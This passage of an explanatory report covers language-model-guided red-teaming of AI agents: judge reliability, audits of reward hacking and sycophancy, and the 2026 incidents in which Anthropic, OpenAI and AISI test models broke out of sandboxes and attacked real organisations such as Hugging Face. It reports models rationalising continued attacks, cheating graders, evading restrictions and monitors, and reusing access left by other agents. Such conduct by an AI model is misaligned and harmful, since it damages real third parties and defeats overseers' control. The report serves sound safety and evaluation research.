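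Another possible cause, according to Erdem, is that Qwen kept its whole conversation history while the other models kept only about five exchanges. But GPT-4o-mini reused credentials with a history as short as Claude's and Gemini's, so history length can't be the full explanation.

Repeated runs make up for some of these differences. If runs are independent, ten runs with Qwen have a 99.7% chance of breaking into the web shop at least once. But 100 runs with Gemini produced no attempts to reuse the credentials, so a tester would probably have to change the model or its instructions.

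### What the guide has read

Changing the reference material can matter as much as changing the model that guides the search. Slater and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as Petri auditors, with Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets. The targets acted as coding agents in audits of up to 60 turns. The audits tested for harmful compliance, sycophancy (here, supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user), and reward hacking (using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task).

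Some auditors had no extra material. Others had an open-source codebase for inspiration, or transcripts of the target on a related benchmark along with the benchmark's abstract. Three other models scored each audit from 1 to 10. These are the average scores for reward hacking, with 18 to 20 audits behind each:

| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
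| GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 on DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 on Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

With no extra material, GPT-5.6 Sol's audits suggest that neither target cheats much, while Grok's suggest that both do. Slater and colleagues summarise the effect of the material as an odds ratio, the factor by which the material multiplies the odds of scoring above any given level. Across all four pairs, the odds ratio was 24.7 for transcripts (95% confidence interval 12 to 49) and 0.28 for the codebase (0.15 to 0.52).

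The transcripts contributed little. Auditors given only the abstract showed most of the same increase, probably because it explained what kind of situation to create. With another team's description of reward hacking, the transcripts no longer raised the scores. The drop with a codebase was more consistent, recurring in three of the four pairs with a different set of codebases. A codebase may limit the scenarios the auditor comes up with, or a realistic setting may make the target less likely to cheat. If the second explanation is right, the lower score is the better estimate of how the agent behaves in real use.

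Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours, but the difference between the targets still depended on the auditor. With a codebase, DeepSeek averaged 4.1 for sycophancy and Grok 5.0 in GPT-5.6 Sol's audits, while in Grok's audits DeepSeek averaged 6.5 and Grok 2.8. The 0.9-point difference in GPT-5.6 Sol's audits is within the noise, but the two auditors' estimates of the difference between the targets are 4.6 points apart, with a margin of error of about 2. A developer choosing the less sycophantic model would get a clear answer from Grok's audits but not from GPT-5.6 Sol's.

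### Does a guide miss its own family's failures?

The sycophancy scores fit the idea of a shared blind spot. Under all three conditions, Grok drew more sycophancy than GPT-5.6 Sol did when the target was DeepSeek, but less when the target was a copy of Grok. The reward hacking scores don't fit, because with no extra material, Grok's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was larger against a copy of itself than against DeepSeek. Slater and colleagues didn't design the experiment to test this, and it includes only one pair of models from the same family.

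No study described here has shown that a guiding model systematically misses failures in models from its own family. The idea is an inference, mostly from the mistakes models make on exam questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

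Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. In the collection of 71 models, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to the rate of agreement, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added more than 5. In the larger collection, sharing a company and sharing an architecture each added about 7 points, more than accuracy did.

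Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. They built on a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they are actually right or wrong together on 90% of questions, their similarity is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Goel and colleagues' version also distinguishes between different wrong answers and accounts for the probability each model gives to every option. They also applied it to AI judges, which tend to favour models similar to themselves.

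Results from exam questions may not carry over to red-teaming, since two models that give the same wrong answer about chemistry may not miss the same attack. A shared weakness could even help the guide. A model that readily follows instructions in text that looks like a notice from the mail system may also readily produce such notices when it writes attacks on a similar model.

A direct test would run guides from several model families against targets from the same families, with equal budgets. The experimenter would then check whether same-family pairs find fewer failures than expected from the guide's average over all targets and the target's average over all guides. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with several families in both roles, so their data might answer the question for chatbots.

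### Teams of different guides

If guides overlook different failures, using several of them should find more. How much more depends on how far their oversights overlap. Suppose each guide misses 40% of an agent's failures. In one case the misses are independent. In the other, half of each guide's misses are failures that no guide can find, and the rest are independent:

| Number of guides | Missed by all, independent | Missed by all, half shared |
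|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6% | 21% |
| 5 | 1% | 20% |

When the models guiding the search all miss the same failures, adding a third model uncovers few new ones, and adding a fifth uncovers almost none.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation of hiring. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of the applicants for the same job description. If 20 employers ranked the applicants at random, 0.75^20, or 0.3%, would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some applicants are unsuitable, and several models should agree on them, so the 20% doesn't measure shared error alone.

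There are also some questions that no model in a large group answers correctly. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 problems, out of more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. A similar 38th model would probably solve few of them.

AgentBreaker, an open-source scanner that NVIDIA researchers presented in August 2026, uses several language models as attackers and others to recommend what to try next when an attack fails. The scanner maps what an agent's tools can do, looks for weaknesses and attempts to exploit them. The researchers told the Black Hat security conference that mixing models made the results more diverse and stopped the scanner from stalling, according to SC Media. The article gives no measurement of how much the mixture helped.

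The figures the article does give compare single models as attackers. Fine-tuning NVIDIA's small Nemotron model raised its "exploit success rate" from 52.4% to 66.1%, close to the 68.2% of Claude Opus 4.5. The article doesn't define that rate or a second one, on which the same two models scored only 14% and 16.1%. These are a vendor's claims about its own tool and model, so they justify an independent comparison but can't replace one.

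Such a comparison would have to hold the total budget fixed. If five guides share 300 proposals, each writes 60, and a weak guide uses up proposals that the best guide could have written. The baseline should therefore be the best single guide writing all 300. The experimenter should also count the verified attacks that only one member of the team found. If a guide finds none of these over several repeated runs, its share of the budget would be better used on another model or on the random steps and evenly drawn categories described earlier.

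## What can the results of a guided search prove?

Suppose a guided search makes the office assistant hide the contract deadline in 30 of 100 tests, a random search does so in 5, and neither gets it to reveal a password. One verified attack is enough to show that planted text can make the assistant hide a deadline. Showing that the guided search is the better method requires a fair comparison, and concluding that password leaks are rare requires knowing how the tests relate to real use.

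### What one verified attack establishes

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call the first use of red-teaming an "existence proof". A developer who sees how the assistant came to hide the deadline can start fixing the problem without knowing how many attempts the search needed.

The criteria that Bhatt and colleagues use for a verified attack establish the order of events but don't prove the cause. If the user had asked the assistant to tidy the inbox, it might have marked the email as read even without the planted instruction, and the run could still meet the criteria. A stronger check is to run the assistant repeatedly from the same saved state, with and without the planted instruction. If the assistant marks the email as read in eight of ten runs with the instruction and in none of ten without it, the instruction is almost certainly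 the cause.

### How often judges are wrong

A person or a language model has to judge many failures, such as a misleading summary. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judge models' verdicts with human labels on chatbots' replies to five kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

However, the researchers labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so plain refusals and other easy cases were mostly missing. The result therefore measures how well a second judge corrects a first one, and says little about accuracy over a whole search. People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies as harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints this share as 78%, which contradicts both its counts and its statement that higher harm ratings were rarer.)

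Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges, each from a different model family, confirm it. That removes errors that only one judge makes. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which almost all of its judges agreed and were wrong.

When real successes are rare, many of the successes an evaluator reports can be false even if its error rate is low. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight common evaluators to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models under attack. A person counted 48 successes. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, missed three of these and wrongly flagged 20 of the other 992 replies. Its false-positive rate was 2%, but 31% of the successes it reported were false.

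The choice of evaluator could even reverse a conclusion. These are the measured success rates against the two models:

| Evaluator | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed many successful requests for misinformation, while OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Only the second difference between the models remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and it came from errors. One of the researchers labelled all the replies, so another person might have judged some of them differently. Few studies explain how they decide what counts as harmful. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

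Judges of tool-using agents seem to do better, probably because the log records what the agent did. In *SynChain* (2026), people checked 100 records of agents under attack without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 96, and the other four were false alarms. *INFUSE* (2026) had three models from different companies judge 2,996 trajectories, and each pair of models agreed on 93.5 to 94.8% of them. When one of the models judged 388 trajectories a second time, its verdicts matched the first ones only 90.2% of the time, so some of the disagreement between judges is noise.

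The agent's own account of events can mislead a judge. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on ordinary computer tasks and found that they accepted failed attempts as successes three times as often as they rejected successful ones. The judges relied far more on what the agent wrote than on the screenshots. If the office assistant said it had hidden an email but the tool call had failed, such a judge might report an attack that never took effect.

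### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues found that judges prefer models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. This bias is hard to measure because the answers a model prefers from its own family may simply be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping the answers the same and changing the judge. Across four families of open models, an answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from other judges. A simpler calculation had made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, but with answer quality held constant, both had a bias of 7.6 points.

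This may be partly because judges prefer text they find predictable. Accounting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61% in Awuni and colleagues' statistical model, although this doesn't prove that predictability causes the effect. A preference for predictable text would explain why hiding the models' names does little to reduce the bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that hiding them removed only about 8% of the bias in tests with medical answers.

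Other evidence suggests that self-preference is a smaller problem. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that uncertainty can look like self-preference, because a judge that can't identify the better answer may choose a wrong one whoever wrote it. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that its judges were more lenient towards models from their own families. In *INFUSE*, GPT-4o-mini was 2.4 points more lenient towards agents from its own family, far less than the differences between the agents.

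In red-teaming, a biased judge can overcount or undercount successful attacks, depending on whether it favours the attacker or the target. *AgentRedBench* (2026) used a Haiku model as both attacker and judge, then had GPT-5.4 judge the same 178 attempts. The two judges disagreed on 14 attempts about whether harm had occurred, and in 11 of those only GPT-5.4 reported harm. The paper treats this as the opposite of self-preference, because a judge biased towards its own attacks would report too many successes. But it also says that Haiku filled every role in this run. If that includes the target, leniency towards the target's replies would produce the same pattern. A judge from a different model family than the attacker and the target avoids both problems.

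### The maximum of many scores

Judge errors accumulate when the result of a search is its highest score. If each scored step has a false-positive rate *f*, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With a false-positive rate of 1% per reply, a 12-turn conversation has an 11% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A beam search with 96 scored replies, like the one Jao and Lampinen ran, has a 62% chance. Even if the office assistant never failed, the beam search would seem to find failures over five times as often as the single conversation.

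Real errors are not independent. A judge that misinterprets one request to tidy the inbox will probably misinterpret the next one too, which makes the total smaller than 62%. On the other hand, a search that continues from high-scoring branches tends to find replies that the judge overrates.

This seems to happen in practice. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the reply that looks most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but it had the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that people considered harmful.

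Checking every flagged step a second time greatly reduces false alarms if the second check's errors are independent of the first judge's. If each has a 1% false-positive rate, both would be wrong on 0.01% of harmless steps, and the chance of at least one false alarm over 96 steps would fall from 62% to about 1%. A program that inspects the mailbox is closer to independent of the first judge than a second language model that reads the same conversation.

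### When two success rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and both estimates are accurate.

Their main example of a study that breaks the first condition reported 89% success for a new method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG, the method that optimises strings of text. The new method generated 392 replies to each harmful request and counted the request as a success if the best reply was harmful. GCG generated only one reply per request. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the extra attempts alone could explain the gap.

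Chouldechova and colleagues took the harmful requests from an earlier study and sent each one 50 times, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B, with a setting that made its replies highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. In the earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88%, and most of the others less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but plain repetition is evidently a baseline that any guided search should have to beat.

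The second condition can fail even when both targets face the same judge. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. The measured rate will average

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two targets both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet the judge's verdicts give failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first target's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless replies, but catches 90% of the second's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless replies. A judge's overall accuracy therefore isn't enough to correct a comparison. The tester needs both error rates for each target and each search method, since some methods produce stranger text than others.

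The test cases must also represent real failures. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of supposedly harmful requests that included one for tips on using adult dating apps. They thought only one of the set's ten requests about political activities clearly violated the policy it was meant to test.

### From a search's yield to a failure rate

A guided search concentrates on situations where it expects failures, so its success rate describes its yield and can be far from the rate in real use. Suppose emails with planted instructions make up 0.1% of what the office assistant reads, but half of the guided tests use them:

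| Class of scenario | Share of real use, *p* | Share of tests, *q* | Failure rate | Weight, *p*/*q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email with a planted instruction | 0.1% | 50% | 60% | 0.002 |
| Everything else | 99.9% | 50% | 0% | 1.998 |

The search finds failures in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of tests. In real use the rate is 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.06%, which is 500 times lower. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each test result by *p*/*q*, the scenario's share of real use divided by its share of the tests. Here each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the corrected rate is 30% × 0.002 = 0.06%.

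Now suppose a further 0.05% of real requests involve archiving a newsletter, which always triggers the fault in the mail tool that hides the contract email. The true failure rate is then 0.11%. If the search never proposes archiving, *q* is zero for that class, so its weight is undefined and there is no test result to multiply by it. The estimate stays at 0.06%, however the tester weights the other results.

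Drawing some tests at random from real use makes *q* greater than zero for every class, but the chance that at least one of 30 random draws involves archiving a newsletter is only 1.5%.

Even for scenarios that the search covers, weighting requires knowing *p* and *q*. A developer may be able to estimate *p* from usage logs. Estimating *q* is harder because it requires knowing how likely the guiding model was to propose a particular email, especially if its proposals depend on earlier results. Weighting whole classes avoids that calculation but assumes that the tests in each class resemble real cases. If the search keeps improving its planted emails, the 60% will be too high for ordinary ones. If real attackers also improve theirs, there is no fixed rate to estimate.

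The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to test a random sample of ordinary use. If the true rate is 0.06%, about 5,000 tests would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### Forecasting failures that tests have not shown

Running each test many times can reveal risk before any single test fails. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate what they call a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then forecast how high this probability will be for the worst query in a much larger set:

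1. They draw queries at random and estimate the elicitation probability *P* of each.
2. They convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *P*).
3. For the ten highest scores, they fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. They extend the line to rarer queries.

For example, if the worst query in 100 elicits the behaviour 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 does so 1% of the time, the line predicts 4.6% for the worst in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

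Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts mostly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 90,000 queries, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. In most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model's output probabilities. A tester without access to those probabilities has to sample many replies to each query, which would take a lot of compute for an agent that makes several tool calls in every run.

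The method also helped choose a model for writing attacks. With a fixed budget, a tester could buy more queries from the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku or fewer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

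These forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, so the results of a guided search can't simply replace the test queries. Jones and colleagues point out that a search that optimises for failures can find some that are too rare to matter and miss others by searching in the wrong place.

### Tests with known answers

When a search finds no password leaks, a tester can't tell whether there were none or the search missed them. But a tester can plant flaws in advance and count how many the search misses. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, did this with models that predict how patients will fare after a stroke. They trained eight models on data from a large trial and made 24 altered copies, each with one planted flaw. The flaw was an underestimated risk for one group of patients, a reversed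 effect for one risk factor, or a sudden jump in risk with no medical basis. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could run calculations and get predictions from the models, but wasn't told which ones had flaws.

The search found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the evidence is 23 successes in 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 to 99%. The flaw it missed was the smallest reversed risk factor.

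Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these described something real but smaller than the threshold Liu and Yang had set, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the program couldn't find in the model at all. Astra made more reports about models without planted flaws, averaging 17.3 per run compared with 10.0 for models with them. When it did find a planted flaw, it almost always listed it first.

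A program written for the task found all 24 flaws. Its programmers knew which three kinds to look for. Astra's instructions named the same three kinds, so the study doesn't show how well a language model finds a kind of flaw that nobody has described to it. This matters because the most valuable discoveries in red-teaming are often of an unexpected kind.

Liu and Yang also compared Astra with a simple statistical scan. Both listed relationships that a doctor wouldn't expect, such as two conditions that are more dangerous together, and the researchers checked whether these held in patients who joined the trial later. They held for 11% of Astra's 601 relationships, 28% of the scan's 101 and 6% of random pairs. This comparison favored the scan, because its list included only its strongest candidates. When the researchers first filtered both lists with the same check on the original patients,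 33% of Astra's remaining relationships and 30% of the scan's held in the later patients, which is no clear difference.

The false reports may partly reflect the irregularities of real data. In a companion study on simulated patients, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave Astra the same kind of calculation tool. Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarm in 21 runs on networks without one. But that study counted a false alarm only if Astra reported a strong effect in one of the two places where the researchers plant relationships, a much narrower test than checking every problem on a list.

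Auditing games apply the same idea to language models. Liu and Yang describe them as exercises in which teams get different levels of access to a model with a hidden objective. For an agent, the flaw can also be in the tools. A tester could plant the archiving fault and nine others in the simulated mail program and count how many a search finds. If it found eight of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from 49% to 94%, so a precise estimate would require many more faults. Even then, the estimate would apply only to faults like the planted ones.

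### An experiment that would test guidance

A single experiment can combine the separate tests of proposing and ranking described earlier. Suppose it gives these average numbers of distinct, verified techniques per run (the figures are invented):

| Who writes the proposals | Random choice of branches | Guiding model ranks branches |
|---|---|---|
| A program that splices and fills in templates | 2 | 2 |
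| The guiding model | 6 | 9 |

In the table, the guiding model's proposals add four techniques by themselves. Its ranking adds three more, but only when there are good proposals to choose from. Comparing only the 2 in the top left with the 9 in the bottom right would show that guidance works, but not why it works.

Every version of the search should have the same total budget, including the model calls used for ranking. A version that chooses at random can then use the calls it doesn't need for ranking to explore more branches. Those branches also give the judge more chances to make a mistake, so only attacks that pass an independent check should count. The check should include both a program that inspects the final state of the mailbox and repeat runs without the planted text. Whoever carries it out shouldn't know which version produced the attack.

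The same applies to whoever sorts the verified attacks by technique, using a classification fixed in advance. Without this sorting, a search that found 30 rewordings of one false claim could score higher than a search that found five different weaknesses.

Because results vary so much between random seeds, each version needs many runs. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting the difference between 6 and 9 techniques takes about 28 runs of each version if the standard deviation is 4 in every version. Showing that ranking helps more with the guiding model's proposals than with the program's takes about 56 runs of each, because that comparison combines the noise of all four versions.

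For some of the runs, the experimenter should plant faults in the office, including kinds that the guiding model's instructions don't mention, to measure what each version misses. The experimenter should also run the agent on a random sample of ordinary tasks, since none of the four versions can show how often the agent fails in real use.

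## What happens when a planning model acts outside the test?

All four versions of that experiment should stay inside the simulated office. This is fairly easy to ensure when the guiding model only writes messages, but harder when it has live tools of its own, such as a shell and a network connection. The tester then sets a goal and the model chooses the intermediate steps. Nobody can approve those steps in advance, because testers use a model precisely so that it may think of steps they wouldn't. The limits of the test environment therefore have to hold against anything the model might try. If one of those limits is missing, an attack meant for an invented company can hit a real one.

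Cybersecurity tests put unusual pressure on those limits. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), these tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times.

### Three tests that reached real systems

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that models had acted against real organisations while being tested on hacking exercises. None of these models was guiding a search for another agent's failures.

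In Anthropic's exercises, Claude models were allowed to attack the systems of invented companies and were told that they had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic then paused its cyber evaluations, isolated high-risk ones more strictly and added a monitor that blocks suspicious actions before they run.

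OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents under evaluation got around a restriction meant to keep them off the internet, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. There they obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI now requires them for all tests in which its more capable models use tools.

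AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had neither authorised nor explicitly forbidden actions against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm. Its teams must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run.

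These counts are equivalent to one run in 23,500 for Anthropic and one in 12 for AISI, but neither rate applies generally to models that plan attacks. Four of Anthropic's six runs used the same scenario, in which the invented company shared its name with a real website. At AISI, some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the ten runs weren't independent.

Even at a rate as low as Anthropic's, a search of 10,000 runs would have a 35% chance of at least one intrusion if every run carried that risk independently.

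### A faulty boundary or a reckless model

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' reasoning kept referring to the real systems as part of a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to reasoning biased towards justifying continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

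The new evidence comes mainly from restarting the models at points in the original transcripts and changing what they saw:

- Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
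- An unreleased research model had stopped by itself in the original run, which Anthropic at first treated as encouraging. In most of the reruns, it carried on.

Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, attributes the problem to isolation controls that his company had not configured as intended, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. The faulty configuration explains how the models got onto the internet, but not what they did once they were there.

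AISI's test is better evidence on that question, because no boundary failed and some agents still targeted real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution. But agents also went out of bounds when they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agents understood that their actions were real.

Newer models aren't reliably safer. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Before each harmful action, the newer models wrote that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the 30% may not predict what they would do on a real network. By contrast, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempts unsanctioned attacks in simulations more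 often than the company's earlier models did.

### What carries over to a guiding model

Red-teaming searches share some of the conditions behind these incidents, although the incident rates don't apply to such searches in general. Testers often weaken a guiding model's safeguards to avoid refusals, and the models in all three incidents also ran with reduced safeguards. Anthropic found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it first reported. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A tester who removes safeguards to get wider coverage therefore needs stronger limits elsewhere.

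A guiding model may also face a task with no solution. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution before they run it. Red-teamers usually can't do this, because they are searching to find out whether, for example, the office assistant will ever reveal a password. They can let the guiding model end a run by reporting that it found no failure, and count that as a legitimate result. OpenAI is taking a similar approach in training by rewarding models that stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

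Wrong beliefs about the judge can also prolong an attack. Most of OpenAI's agents already had the answers they needed, through cheating, but thought the grader would also check how they had obtained them. Many of them therefore spent days attacking Hugging Face, which couldn't raise their scores because the grader made no such check. A fixed limit on time and steps would contain this sort of mistake, but it would also miss some findings that need long runs.

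### Exposure in three set-ups

How much damage a guiding model can do depends mainly on its tools:

| The guiding model can | A bad step can affect | Containment depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Only write text | Whatever the target's tools can reach | The target's environment |
| Act in a simulated environment | Nothing outside if the tool results are invented; whatever the sandbox can reach if real software runs | The sandbox's isolation |
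| Act with network access | Any person or system it can reach | Restrictions on destinations, live monitoring and the model's own restraint |

A guide model that only writes text can still cause harm if the target agent is connected to real systems. For example, if the office assistant had a working mail account, a successful prompt from *T-MAP* could make it send a false deadline to real colleagues.

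The basic form of Petri avoids this because the auditor invents the result of every tool call. A sandbox running real software gives more realistic results but needs a working boundary, which was missing in Anthropic's incidents.

According to Bloomberg, Lahav and AISI have argued that controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet, may be the best way to test some models' hacking abilities. This argument is reasonable for measuring what an attacker could achieve online, but much weaker for finding failures in an office assistant, because a mail server inside the sandbox can deliver every planted newsletter the test needs.

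### Limits on what a planner may touch

Anthropic's August 2026 conditions for outside testers begin with isolation. A cyber evaluation should have no internet access by default, and its only outside connection should be to the model. Testers should check the isolation before every evaluation and have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close supervision.

Anthropic also wants every prompt to list the permitted targets, actions and network limits, and to phrase them as instructions. If someone has left a connection open, "You should not access the internet" still applies, while "You do not have internet access" is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated. For the office assistant, the tester should tell the guide to send email only to the listed addresses, rather than that all addresses are fictional. A program outside the model should enforce the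 same list, because experiments with Mythos 5 suggest that some models will not stop without overwhelming evidence.

Live monitoring adds further protection, but a monitor that relies on a model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistakes. When Anthropic tried new monitors of this kind on its own incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they relied on its reasoning that the environment was simulated. AISI discovered its incident from unusual data leaving a test system, a signal that doesn't depend on the agent's stated reasoning.

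The monitor must also be able to stop a run. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026, California alleges that OpenAI detected an agent outside its sandbox within minutes on 20 September, but that the run continued for two hours until people intervened. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made 27 of those incidents public. That doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and objects that the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem.

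The law has so far developed more slowly than the developers' own rules. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could show that it can run them in a controlled way. California is seeking a court order to compel changes.

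### Storing working attacks

Even a search that stays inside its sandbox produces a dangerous archive of working attacks. Anyone who obtains the archive can try the attacks on other agents. The *AgenticRed* experiments showed that attacks that work against a small open model may also work against a commercial one, so a tester can't assume that an archive is harmless because the target was a research model.

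Other agents may also use information or access that a planning model leaves behind, as agents did with what others had left in both the OpenAI and AISI incidents. A search that reuses old attacks should therefore keep its archive outside the test environment and have a program pass entries to the guiding model one at a time. Saved trajectories also need checking for passwords and personal data before anyone shares them.

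Deleting the attacks would remove these risks, but developers need working examples to retrain their agents and other researchers need them to verify the results. A sensible compromise is to give the developer each attack's full text and trajectory and publish the search method, the general technique and the success rate with its denominator. Independent reviewers can check the rest in private. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript for other researchers to study, and has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, much wider access to its records.

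### Telling the people affected

In software security, researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the vendor time to fix it before they publish. AISI has worked with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on adapting this practice to AI safeguards. Anthropic has a public disclosure policy and a form for reporting vulnerabilities, and AISI says it and CAISI work directly with developers to find and fix weaknesses. But Dheekonda and colleagues published outputs from their attacks on Llama 4 Scout without first coordinating with Meta.

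Deciding when to publish is harder for attacks on models than for ordinary software flaws. A developer can repair the archiving fault in the office's mail tool and confirm that the repair worked. An agent trained to resist one false claim of consent may still accept another version, and the same technique may work on several companies' models. Whoever finds the technique may need to notify all the companies, and none of them can promise a complete fix by a given date.

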